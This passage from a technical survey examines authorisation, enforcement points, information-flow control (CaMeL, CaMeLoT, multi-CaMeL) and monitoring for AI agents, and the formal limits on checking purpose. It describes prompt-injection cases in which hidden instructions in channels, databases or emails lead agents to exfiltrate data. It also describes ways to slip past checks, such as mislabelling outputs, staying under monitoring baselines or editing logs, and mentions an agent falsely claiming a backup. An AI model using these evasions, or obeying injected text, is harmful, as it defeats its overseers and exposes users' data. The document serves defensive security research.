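where *B* is the budget and the sum covers all earlier payments under the same mandate. Trade coverage in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes why this is awkward for card payments. A shopper lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries, and the first purchase is $70. If the next two are $90 and $85, the total is $245, and a fourth purchase of $60 breaks the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The shop can't tell from its own till, particularly if the other three purchases were elsewhere. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for payment cards, has proposed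 a shared service where the companies handling a payment could register and look up a customer's instructions.

The specifications still contain inconsistencies that could matter in practice. AP2's rules state amounts in whole cents, but its example of a price range has a maximum of "100.50". A shop's software that read this as cents would set a limit of about a dollar. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* points out that AP2 also contradicts itself about signatures. The payment side receives a hash of the basket, so someone could hash likely baskets and compare the results to find out what the customer bought. One AP2 page prevents this by banning signature methods that involve no randomness, while another permits them if the basket itself contains enough random data.

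### Tying a token to the agent's configuration

Verifiable Intent identifies the agent by its key, but no one can tell from a key what software is using it. Someone could rewrite the agent's instructions the day after the user signs, and the key would still produce valid signatures.

Agentic JWT is an attempt to solve this. Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, proposes it as an extension of OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard by which one program obtains a token to act for a user at another service. Under Goswami's scheme the developer first registers the agent with the server that issues tokens. The server computes a checksum, which is a hash of the agent's setup:

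$$c = \text{SHA-256}(\text{identifier}, \text{system prompt}, \text{tools}, \text{settings})$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the settings include which model the agent uses. Each time the agent needs a token, a small library inside the application recomputes the checksum from the running agent. If someone has added a tool or reworded the prompt, the new checksum differs from the registered one and the server does not issue a token. If the checksums match, the server issues a token that lasts about five minutes and contains the checksum, the scope and the agent's public key.

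Goswami's running example is a group of agents that repair vulnerable software. A supervisor agent passes work to a planner, which passes it to a patcher that can write to the code. The server can hold a list of steps for this job and refuse the patcher a token until a person has approved the plan. That check is off by default. It also relies on a list of completed steps that the client sends with its request, so a server that trusts that list could accept an approval that never happened. Goswami recommends that servers keep their own record of who delegated what.

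By default, the checksum covers each tool's name, description and inputs, but not its code. A developer or an intruder could rewrite the patcher's "create_patch" tool to install something else without changing the checksum. A stricter setting also hashes the code, but it requires registering the agent again after every change.

Prompt injection also leaves the checksum unchanged, because the attacker's text arrives in a web page or a file while the system prompt stays the same. In a table of threats, Goswami relies on input validation to address it. An earlier paper on the same design, *Agentic JWT* (2025), reports that a prototype blocked "prompt-injection pathways", impersonation and requests outside the agent's scope with less than a millisecond of delay, but it leaves the full experimental results to a later publication. The two accounts are compatible if the prototype only stopped injected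 agents from exceeding their scope, which would leave them free to do damage within it.

Goswami calls the result an "intent token". Its "intent" section contains the name of the workflow, the current step, the agent carrying it out, and hashes of the delegation chain and of the completed steps, but it has no field for the user's request. The child's racket would pass both systems' checks if they were used together. Agentic JWT would help to show that the shopping agent still had its registered prompt and tools, and Verifiable Intent would show that the agent's $257 basket was within the user's limits.

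### What a valid signature proves

If all the checks on the $257 basket succeed, they show that Tennis Warehouse signed this basket at these prices and that whoever controls the agent's key approved the basket and its payment. They also show that whoever controls the user's key approved the limits, that the purchase meets the limits software can check, and that nobody has altered these records since. As long as the keys stay secret, this is very strong evidence, and a customer who claims never to have authorised the agent would have trouble explaining it away.

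However, AP2 also lets a merchant accept a mandate signed with the key of the agent's provider instead of the user's, if the provider is on a list of trusted providers. The open mandates in AP2's samples carry the key label "agent-provider-key-1". Such a signature proves that the provider vouches for the user's approval, so the merchant has to trust that the provider asked the user.

When the user does sign, the merchant trusts the approval screen instead. AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes a sample request for the user to approve one "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150. One block of data contains the words and prices for the screen, and another contains the mandates the approval will authorise. The signature reflects what the user understood only if the two blocks agree.

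AP2's mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes about "what the user, and each role saw", but neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent determines who gets a refund. For the three tennis balls at $5.99, the evidence would be nearly complete. For the racket, the user's signature proves only that they permitted a purchase within the limits they signed.

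## Checking actions outside the model

A signed limit has no effect until some software compares an action with it. When an agent buys a racket, the shop and the card company check the purchase against the limit. When an agent deletes a file or emails a colleague, often no outside party does this, so whoever runs the agent has to install their own check.

Security engineers have had a standard for such checks since 1972, when James Anderson described the *reference monitor* in a planning study for the US Air Force. On a shared computer, every attempt by a program to use a file or device would go through one component, which checked whether the program had permission. Anderson required that programs be unable to bypass or alter this component, and that it be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A large language model is too large to meet the last requirement, which is one reason to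 keep the check outside the model.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need a check outside the model at every tool call. The alternative, giving an agent a broad credential when it starts work, in effect approves everything the agent later does with that credential.

### One email through an enforcement point

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) follows one request through an enforcement point that Faramesh Labs has built. The request is from an agent to send an email to a@x.com with the subject "hi" and the text "ok".

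1. The software rewrites the request in a standard form, discarding details that it treats as irrelevant. The model might list the fields in another order, leave a space after "ok" or add an empty field, and all these versions become the same text with the same hash.
2. It compares the request with the current rules (version 12 in this example) and a snapshot of the system's state. It then allows the request, denies it or holds it for a person to approve. Here it holds the email. The same request, rules and state always lead to the same decision.
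3. It records the request's hash, the version of the rules, a hash of the state, the decision and the time. Each record also contains the hash of the record before it.
4. Once a person approves the email, it signs a permit for that exact request. The email tool refuses anything that arrives without a valid permit.

In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new request. When the check timed out or a kill switch was on, none of the 200 requests went ahead. A typical decision took about two milliseconds. When 64 processes running at once sent a million copies of one request, the software never carried it out twice. This could help prevent the double purchases that AP2 relies on the agent to avoid, but a second basket with one extra can of balls would have a different hash, so it would count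 as a new request.

Fatmi reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal running, a score that every execution without a valid permit lowers. Taken literally, that means seven such executions in every 10,000 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures, since none of the listed attacks succeeded. Fatmi attributes the 0.07% gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software was designed to introduce, so the measure may include attempts that the tool refused.

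If the design works as described, nothing the model writes can send an email without a permit. Fatmi places the correctness of the agent's intent outside the system's scope. The guarantee also requires the same check on every route to the outside world. An agent that can run shell commands and knows a mail server's password might send the email without using the email tool. *Kairos* (2026) gives a real example in FORGE, an enforcement layer for agents that does not cover direct network connections or the effects of shell commands.

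*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) tries to remove the other routes altogether. It proposes writing agents' programs in a language that has no command for sending an email or opening a file. A program can only describe the action it wants, and separate software decides whether to allow it, records the decision, and carries out the action if it is allowed. McCann calls these descriptions "intents", but they describe only proposed actions, not anyone's goals.

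Checking a single request is much easier than checking a whole program, because Rice's theorem limits only what software can decide about programs. Deciding whether an $80 refund is below a $100 limit takes a single comparison. McCann has computer-checked proofs that, in this language, nothing happens without a prior decision to allow it. The proofs don't cover an agent that can also start an ordinary Python program. They also don't show that the limit is sensible, so they would still hold if an administrator typed $10,000 instead of $100.

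Like Fatmi, McCann chains the records with hashes, and claims an auditor can verify them using only the records and the hash function. This claim is too strong because anyone can compute the hashes, so an insider who controls all the records could change an old one and recalculate the hashes from that point on. An auditor would catch this only with a copy of a hash that was saved before the change and that the insider couldn't alter.

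A check on individual calls can also miss their combined effect. An agent with permission to read any customer's record might copy the whole database through 50,000 separate reads. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limiting such cumulative effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. An enforcement point can include a running total in the state it checks, as AP2 does for budgets, but someone has to decide in advance what to count.

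### Passing on less authority

An agent that gives work to another agent usually has to pass on some authority. *Attenuation* is the rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has.

Patil illustrates this with a claim for disability benefits. SentinelAgent's central service gives an intake agent authority to read records and check eligibility. The intake agent needs someone's file, so it calls a records agent and passes on only the authority to read records. Now extend the example with a third agent that summarises the file. If the records agent asks for this agent to have authority both to read records and to check eligibility, the service refuses, because the records agent can't check eligibility itself. The intake agent's wider authority makes no difference. Patil writes the rule as

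$$\sigma_{i+1} \subseteq \sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the set of actions that agent *i* may take, and the symbol means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For the three agents, this gives $\sigma_3 \subseteq \sigma_2 \subseteq \sigma_1$. However long the chain grows, no agent in it can receive an authority that the first agent lacked.

SentinelAgent enforces the rule by having the central service sign every token after comparing the two sets. Agents can't sign tokens. Patil also mentions the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses an open token format called Biscuit. The holder of a Biscuit token can add a restriction, such as "only this citizen's records", without contacting whoever issued it. A signature covers each addition, so the next agent can add more restrictions but can't remove one without invalidating the token.

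#### SentinelAgent's six fixed properties

Attenuation is one of six properties that SentinelAgent's service enforces with fixed checks, separately from its intent check.

| Property | What the service enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing authority | Each agent's scope stays within the scope of the agent that called it | The first scope may be too broad |
| Keeping policies | Security rules attached at the start stay attached, and another organisation can only add to them | The rules may not cover the harm in question |
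| Tracing actions | Each token contains the hash of the token before it, so an auditor can trace an action back to a person | Tracing takes place after the action |
| Containing violations | Once the service revokes a token, high-risk tools stop at once and medium-risk tools stop at the next scheduled check | Low-risk tools can continue until an audit |
| Permitted calls | A proxy blocks any call that isn't on the agent's list | The agent may misuse a call that is on the list |
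| Permitted outputs | A validator blocks any type of output that isn't on the list | An output of a permitted type may be biased or wrong |

In Patil's example, the records agent tries to send data to an outside address, and the proxy blocks the call because it isn't on the list. The agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, which the validator blocks because only record data, summaries and counts are allowed. However, the validator reads a label for the type of output and doesn't examine the content. If a compromised agent could choose its own labels, it could label the profile a "summary", and the check would again depend on the agent's own description of its output.

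Patil described the design in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state can change, and ran a program that checks every state the description can reach. In the larger of two configurations, the program checked 2,744,789 states, and none violated any of the six properties. This is more thorough than ordinary testing because it covers every sequence of events the description allows.

But the program examined a finite model of the design, while the central service (DAS) is about 350 lines of separate code. Patil acknowledges that the properties are "design guarantees contingent on correct DAS implementation" and compares them to the guarantees of a programming language, which depend on a correct compiler. A mistake could arise from an inconsistency in Patil's paper. The formal definition permits only listed types of output, but the protocol description has the validator look for prohibited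 types. A programmer who followed the description would build a service that accepts any unfamiliar type label, and the result of the model check would stay the same.

On Patil's benchmark, the lists of permitted calls and outputs caught all 150 attacks without the intent check, and they blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios. Patil built each attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. Patil concedes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, returned a permitted type of output and came with an innocent description.

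The signing keys also need protection. SentinelAgent puts each agent's list of permitted calls inside the signed token so that the agent cannot edit its own rules. This protection fails if an attacker gets the key, and Patil writes that all the guarantees are void if someone compromises the signing service. The prototype uses the same secret key to sign tokens and to check them, so any component that can check a token could also forge one. Patil simulated a version in which two out of three copies of the service must sign. It kept working safely when one copy crashed or misbehaved, and it refused to issue tokens when two copies crashed.

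### Controlling where data can go

Permission to use a tool doesn't limit what data an agent puts into it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that when a system only restricts which services an agent can reach, and email is one of them, injected text can still get confidential data out in a plausible message. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one map of who gave authority to whom and another of where each piece of information came from and where it may go. An inbox belongs on both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it.

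*Information-flow control* enforces rules about where information can go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applied it to agents with a system called CaMeL, which uses two language models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to do the job. It never sees what the tools return. The *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it can't call tools and can only return values, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program.

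*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker might post a message in the channel telling the agent to delete everyone's files. The message may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step that deletes files, and the quarantined model can't add one.

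The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (who may see it). Before each tool call, a short rule checks these labels and allows or denies the call. One rule allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. Another compares readers with recipients, so that details of a private meeting can go only to the people invited.

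These rules also block harmless work. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop the messages to both the attacker's address and Bob's real address, because both addresses came from the channel and have the same label. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and an extension of it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks present. CaMeL completed 49. Seventeen of the others broke rules in both systems, and in another 22 the program ran in both but didn't do what the user wanted. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, since the model has to write a whole program before it can act.

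#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, so it can't enforce a rule about what must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it gives the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

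The researchers tested CaMeLoT on a security team's agent, under a rule that a person must approve cutting any computer off from the network. In one request, the user told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, so the rule held even against the user's instruction. It also caught all seven faulty plans that the researchers wrote by hand, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows which rules require checking the whole plan, but doesn't measure how safe either system is in general.

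*Operationalizing CaMeL* argued that programs in Python, the language CaMeL uses, are hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT can do so partly because CaMeL allows only a restricted form of Python, and partly because CaMeLoT treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo. The other six depended on facts that nobody can know beforehand, such as who will have access to a shared file when the program reaches it.

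#### When several agents use CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. They asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both safely treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message instructing the third agent. The third agent's privileged model treated that message as its user's request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

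Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The software that runs the program rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned, and data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. They tested five models, with 949 attacks on each combination of model and setup. They measured the defense's drawbacks on a different benchmark, in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment.

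| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, average of five models | baseline | 21.6 points lower | about 25 points lower |
| Tasks completed, average of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | baseline | 13.4 points lower | about 14 points lower |

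The loss is smaller for stronger models, but 14 points is still a lot. The benefit for GPT-5.5 is also hard to judge from this test, because no attack succeeded against it even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program has to be complete before the agent has seen any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs a second one and fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program allowed for the possibility. Some agents also used data for a nearby date or a different machine when they couldn't find what the task asked for. The calling agent's program continued with that data, so the answer was about the wrong date or machine even though nobody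 had tampered with the plan.

#### What CaMeL guarantees

If everything works as designed, untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is. It can still influence which of the planned steps run. Suppose the program orders from one supplier if its website lists the part as in stock, and from another if it doesn't. Whoever controls the website then chooses the supplier. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this as a limit of the method. They also ran their tests without any rules about sources and readers, so the results show that attackers couldn't change the plan but don't measure how well such rules would protect the data.

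Those rules work only if the labels are right. CaMeL can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted text determined it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that their version inherits this flaw. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode because the software lost some labels, while none succeeded against a stricter mode. A partial version of the design may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate on shell commands that borrowed CaMeL's principle of deriving permissions only from the user's request, and the gate left the rate of successful attacks about the same. The researchers limit that finding to their own adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model.

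### Monitoring actions after the fact

The methods described so far are meant to stop an action before it takes effect. The monitoring that Zaitsev recommends instead starts from a record of what the agent has done. *Kairos* describes one such tool, AgentSight, which records the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system, along with the agent's encrypted network traffic. A second model can then compare what the agent's model wrote with what happened on the computer. If an agent claims to have backed up a folder it never opened, the record will show no access to that folder.

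The record alone doesn't show whether an action was wrong. Opening 4,000 files might be theft or an annual audit. The operator therefore needs a *baseline*, a description of what the agent normally does. For example, if a records agent usually opens 30 to 50 files a day, the monitor could raise an alert when the agent opens more than 100.

This method depends on past behaviour being a good guide. A new agent has no history, and an agent that takes on a new kind of task will look suspicious even when it is doing what its user asked. An attacker who copies 45 files a day will stay within the normal range. If the attack began before the operator collected the baseline, the monitor will treat the attack as normal.

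Monitoring also needs a complete record that the agent can't edit. McCann points out that an operator can't prove from ordinary logs that every action was recorded. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off the sensor or delete the log, so the operator has to prevent it from controlling either.

Fatmi and McCann both object that monitoring can't undo an action that has already happened, so even a correct alert may come too late. How much this matters depends on the action. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a customer list once a stranger has it. SentinelAgent makes a similar distinction. It requires permission in advance for deleting records or sending data outside the organisation, and relies on later audits for reading public data.

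## Why a valid authorisation does not establish purpose

An enforcement point can work exactly as designed and still allow an action that defeats the purpose of the permission. Suppose a software company lets its support staff export customer records to handle complaints. Dana, who works in support, tells her agent to export customer 4471's record to her work folder. She might want to check the payments because the customer has complained about a bill, or she might plan to take the record with her to a rival company that has offered her a job.

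The agent makes the same tool call in both versions. Dana has permission to export records and the folder belongs to the company, so the enforcement point allows the call. The authorisation is valid both times, but the company gave it for handling complaints, and only one of the exports is for that purpose.

### One request, two purposes

Let *i* be what somebody is trying to achieve, *C(i)* the request that the agent makes as a result (in the standard form that the enforcement point uses), and *s* the state of the system. The enforcement point's decision, *D*, depends only on the request and the state. If two purposes lead to the same request, then

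$$C(i_1) = C(i_2) \;\Rightarrow\; D(C(i_1), s) = D(C(i_2), s)$$

Allowing the request lets through the export for the rival, while refusing it blocks the export for the complaint. Randomising the decision doesn't help. A check that allows the request with probability *q* lets the bad export through with probability *q* and blocks the good one with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A cleverer algorithm has the same problem, because the information it would need isn't in the request or the state. A manager's approval helps only if the manager knows something more, such as that Dana has a job offer.

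Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests of exactly this kind is for a rival. The check allows honest and dishonest requests at the same rate, so 1 in 1,000 of the exports it authorises is also for a rival. Learning that the export was authorised therefore gives the company no reason to change its estimate of Dana's purpose.

This argument depends on the two requests being identical, and often they won't be. Someone stealing customer data probably wants 50,000 records, or wants them sent to an outside address. A limit of ten records a day and a ban on outside addresses would stop those thefts without anyone knowing the motive, so such rules can still be useful. The argument establishes that some errors must remain whenever a permitted request can serve either purpose, but not how many.

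Fatmi accepted this limit in January 2026, when he left the correctness of intent outside Faramesh's scope. In his paper, "intent" means the agent's proposed request before the software puts it into standard form, so Dana's two exports would count as one intent and have one hash.

Fatmi argues that judging intent would violate the system's guarantees, such as repeatable decisions. That is a fair objection to using a language model whose answers vary from run to run. But an operator could instead put a list of forbidden words at the enforcement point, which would give the same answer every time. The list would still fail on Dana's exports, because the text would be the same in both cases.

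### What history and provenance can separate

An enforcement point can use information beyond the current request. For example, it could allow the export only if customer 4471 has an open complaint, which would stop Dana from taking the record when there isn't one.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a simple example of a check that uses history, a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. Reading a file moves it to the second, where it stops the program if the program tries to send anything. The same message can go out at 9:00 and fail at 9:05 because the program read a file in between. The rule is crude, since it would also stop a message that has nothing to do with the file.

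Information about where a request came from can distinguish other pairs of identical calls, so Surapani and colleagues want the enforcement point to check it alongside the record of who delegated authority. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to export record 4471, the agent might make exactly the call Dana would have made, but the request would have come from the email rather than from Dana.

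| Export that serves the purpose | Export that doesn't | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks while the customer has an open complaint | Dana asks when there is no complaint | History |
| Dana asks | A hidden instruction in an email asks | Provenance |
| Dana asks because of an open complaint | Dana uses the same complaint as cover | Nothing available at the time of the export |
| The agent adds the label "for a support case" | The agent adds the same label to a theft | Nothing in the label |

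More evidence reduces the number of cases the check can't tell apart, but it doesn't eliminate them. If the request, state, history and provenance are the same in two cases, the decision is the same too. Dana can still pass the check by waiting until customer 4471 complains.

Requiring the agent to state its purpose with each request, as in the last row of the table, helps against honest mistakes. If an agent openly labels an export as marketing, a rule can block it. The label is also evidence against Dana if the company later finds out that she lied. But an agent or employee who wants the record for a rival can also write "for a support case", which makes the request identical to a legitimate one. To distinguish the two, the label has to come from a source that the requester doesn't control. A signed note from the complaints system would qualify, although it would prove only that there is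 a complaint.

### What a monitor of actions can enforce

Schneider's paper also contains a general result about monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it before it breaks a rule. This class includes reference monitors and firewalls. Such a monitor can't use information about what the program will do next or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if the policy is a *safety property*, which roughly means a rule that a certain bad thing never happens. The definition is

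$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

where Γ is the set of acceptable runs, σ is one run of the program, σ[..*i*] is its first *i* steps and τ is any way in which the run might continue. In other words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which nothing could make it acceptable. That is the latest point at which the monitor has to step in.

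"Never export a record without permission" is a safety property, because a run violates it at the moment of a forbidden export. "Export a record only if you go on to use it for the complaint" is not a safety property, because no point in a run shows that the rule has been broken. If Dana exports the record and leaves it untouched for a week, she might still use it the next day.

Schneider discusses a similar difficulty with a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever. Replacing "forever" with a maximum waiting time turns that rule into a safety property. The company could likewise require Dana to use the record within seven days. But if she doesn't, the breach occurs at the end of the seventh day, long after the export, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider acknowledges that monitors can't enforce every safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*,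 Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine his result by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Other rules fail because a single run doesn't contain enough information to judge them. Schneider's example is information flow. Suppose an agent reads a customer's record and then tells a stranger that the account is "in order". If the agent would have written the same thing whatever the record contained, the stranger has learned nothing. If it writes this only about customers who have paid, the stranger has learned that the bill is paid. The two runs look the same and differ only in what the agent would have done with another record.

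A monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the one people want. The ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents this kind of leak, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that the extreme version is a policy that permits no runs at all. Installing several monitors also produces a stricter rule, because together they enforce all of their separate rules. If none of them can distinguish Dana's two exports, the combination can't either.

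The result doesn't cover tools that analyse a program before it runs. Schneider excluded them by definition and left open how much more they could enforce. CaMeLoT is one such tool. It searches an agent's whole plan for a path that breaks a rule, and it can enforce some rules about what must happen later. It still wouldn't distinguish the two versions of Dana's case, because the agent's plan in both is to export one record to one folder.

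### Rice's theorem is about programs

Some researchers make the stronger claim that checking an agent's intent is mathematically impossible. Bhatia and Neuman report that Shi and colleagues argued this in a review of agent security, using Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding how programs will behave.

For example, no procedure can determine, for every agent's program, whether it will ever export record 4471. Such a procedure could also be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Someone could take a calculation that exports nothing and write a program that runs it and exports the record only if the calculation finishes. Determining whether this program exports the record would then determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every calculation.

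An enforcement point avoids that question because it only has to compare one actual request with the rules. The theorem also does not prevent a tool from analysing many particular programs correctly, or from rejecting any program it cannot classify.

The theorem also does not explain the difficulty with Dana. If a machine could answer every question about what her agent's program will do, it could predict the export, but its answers would not show whether she means to give the record to a rival.

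Patil argues, by analogy with the theorem rather than by formal reduction, that no deterministic method can judge the intent of task descriptions without ever making an error, unless the descriptions are limited to a formal grammar. But even a formal grammar doesn't seem to be enough. One of Patil's ambiguous descriptions is cross-referencing applicants' data with outside databases, which could be fraud detection or unauthorised surveillance. Rewriting it as a precise command that names the databases and fields would make clear what the agent will do, but it wouldn't show which of those purposes the agency has in mind.

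### Whether anything could settle intent afterwards

Bhatia and Neuman argue that intent isn't formally defined, so a check has no correct answer to match. They add that no later observation can settle the matter, because nobody can see what the user had in mind when giving the instruction. Their own argument doesn't rely on Rice's theorem, which presupposes a well-defined property to decide.

A designer setting the threshold for an intent check would want to compare the check's past scores with what users wanted, but can only compare them with users' complaints, corrections and acceptance.

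Explicit success criteria weaken this argument for some tasks. Bhatia and Neuman's running example is a user who asks an agent to secure a rental apartment. Suppose the user adds that success means a signed lease from 1 September, a rent of at most $1,800 and a commute of at most half an hour. Anyone can check these conditions afterwards. Because the user set them before knowing the result, they also keep people from judging the decision by how it turned out.

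Bhatia and Neuman could reply that these are just rules, and that checking them is rule conformance. That's true, but it makes their claim partly a matter of definition, since any intent that becomes checkable stops counting as intent. The practical issue is how much of the user's intent the rules miss, which varies with the task. They miss almost nothing when a user asks an agent to pay invoice 318 in full, but a lot when the user asks for an apartment. An apartment above a nightclub could satisfy all three conditions, and the user might never have thought to mention noise.

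Success criteria also don't cover what else someone does while meeting them. If the company defines success as resolving the customer's complaint within two days, Dana can do that and still pass on the record. The enforcement point also can't use this criterion to decide whether to allow the export, because the complaint is still unresolved when she requests it.

### Purpose labels in databases

Privacy researchers tried to formalise purpose long before the current dispute about agents, because privacy laws often restrict what an organisation may use personal data for. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) attach purposes to each piece of data and arrange the purposes in a tree. In their example, marketing includes direct marketing, which includes contact by email, phone and post. Email includes special offers and service updates.

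Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. The system grants a request with purpose *p* if

$$p \in \text{Allowed}^{\downarrow} \quad \text{and} \quad p \notin \text{Prohibited}^{\updownarrow}$$

The down arrow adds everything below the allowed purposes in the tree, and the double arrow adds everything above and below the prohibited ones. Suppose the rules for a customer's data allow administration and direct marketing but prohibit email. A request for phone marketing succeeds, and a request for special offers by email fails. A request for "direct marketing" in general also fails, because that would include email.

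These comparisons are exact, but somebody has to supply the purpose. Byun and colleagues have users state it themselves, and the system then checks whether the user's role entitles them to claim it. An administrator can make this check quite precise, for example by allowing the purpose "service updates" only for email marketing staff whose job is to send such updates, during business hours and from particular machines. But if one of those people copies the address list for a rival and enters "service updates", every check succeeds.

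*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) identifies a deeper weakness, which is that such systems usually treat a purpose as a label with no meaning attached. The software can compare the word "treatment" with another label, but it has no definition of what counts as treating somebody. The paper adds to the usual permission check a requirement that the stated purpose be achievable. This would catch Dana if she claimed to need the record for a complaint that the company had already closed, but not if the complaint were still open.

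The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same issue in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid credentials to look up a licence plate in a database in return for about $5,000, although his department allowed searches only for law enforcement. Prosecutors charged him under a computer crime law that covers people who exceed their authorised access. They argued that an employee might lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting and unlawfully open the same file in the afternoon to help with an application to a competitor. The court rejected this reading 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that liability depends on whether the "gates" to that part of the computer were up or down for the person, regardless of motive. The decision interprets one criminal statute, so it doesn't excuse the search,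 which plainly broke the department's policy. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the decision also leaves open whether a gate has to be a technical barrier.

### Purpose as part of a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) propose that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. The plan doesn't have to succeed. A doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for that purpose even if the test reveals nothing.

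They also exclude redundant actions, meaning those that someone could drop from the plan without making the result worse. This is weaker than requiring each action to be necessary. If either a specialist's opinion or an MRI scan would lead to a diagnosis, neither is necessary, but whichever the doctor chooses is still for the purpose of diagnosis.

Tschantz and colleagues tested the definition on people recruited online and analysed 187 responses. Participants read about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a rule that allowed this only for treating the patient. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% thought the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs but the patient got better anyway, only 24% did. The case worker took the same action in every version, and most participants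 based their judgement on the plan behind it, although the wording of the scenarios drew attention to plans and may have influenced the answers.

#### The doctor and the X-ray

The main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's record to that practice. The hospital allows doctors to send records only for treatment, and an auditor suspects he sent this one to make money.

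The auditor builds a model of the situation. With probability 0.9, the X-ray is clear and the doctor can make a diagnosis immediately. Otherwise he has to send it to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points for the purpose of treatment, and each step of delay multiplies the value by a discount factor, because a diagnosis is better sooner than later. With a discount factor of 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), the doctor's options are worth the following once he has the X-ray:

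| X-ray | What the doctor does | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnoses immediately | 12 |
| Clear | Sends the record, then diagnoses | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Sends the record, then diagnoses if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear | Stops | 0 |

If the log shows that the doctor sent the record even though the X-ray was clear, the auditor concludes that the doctor broke the rule. A doctor planning only for treatment would not have sent the record, since sending it delays the diagnosis for no benefit.

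This conclusion depends on the model, in which Tschantz and colleagues assume that a second opinion adds nothing. If it raised the value of the diagnosis from 12 to 14, sending a clear X-ray would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, which is more than 12, so there would be no violation. The method also assumes that the doctor plans perfectly, so it could mistake a confused doctor for a greedy one.

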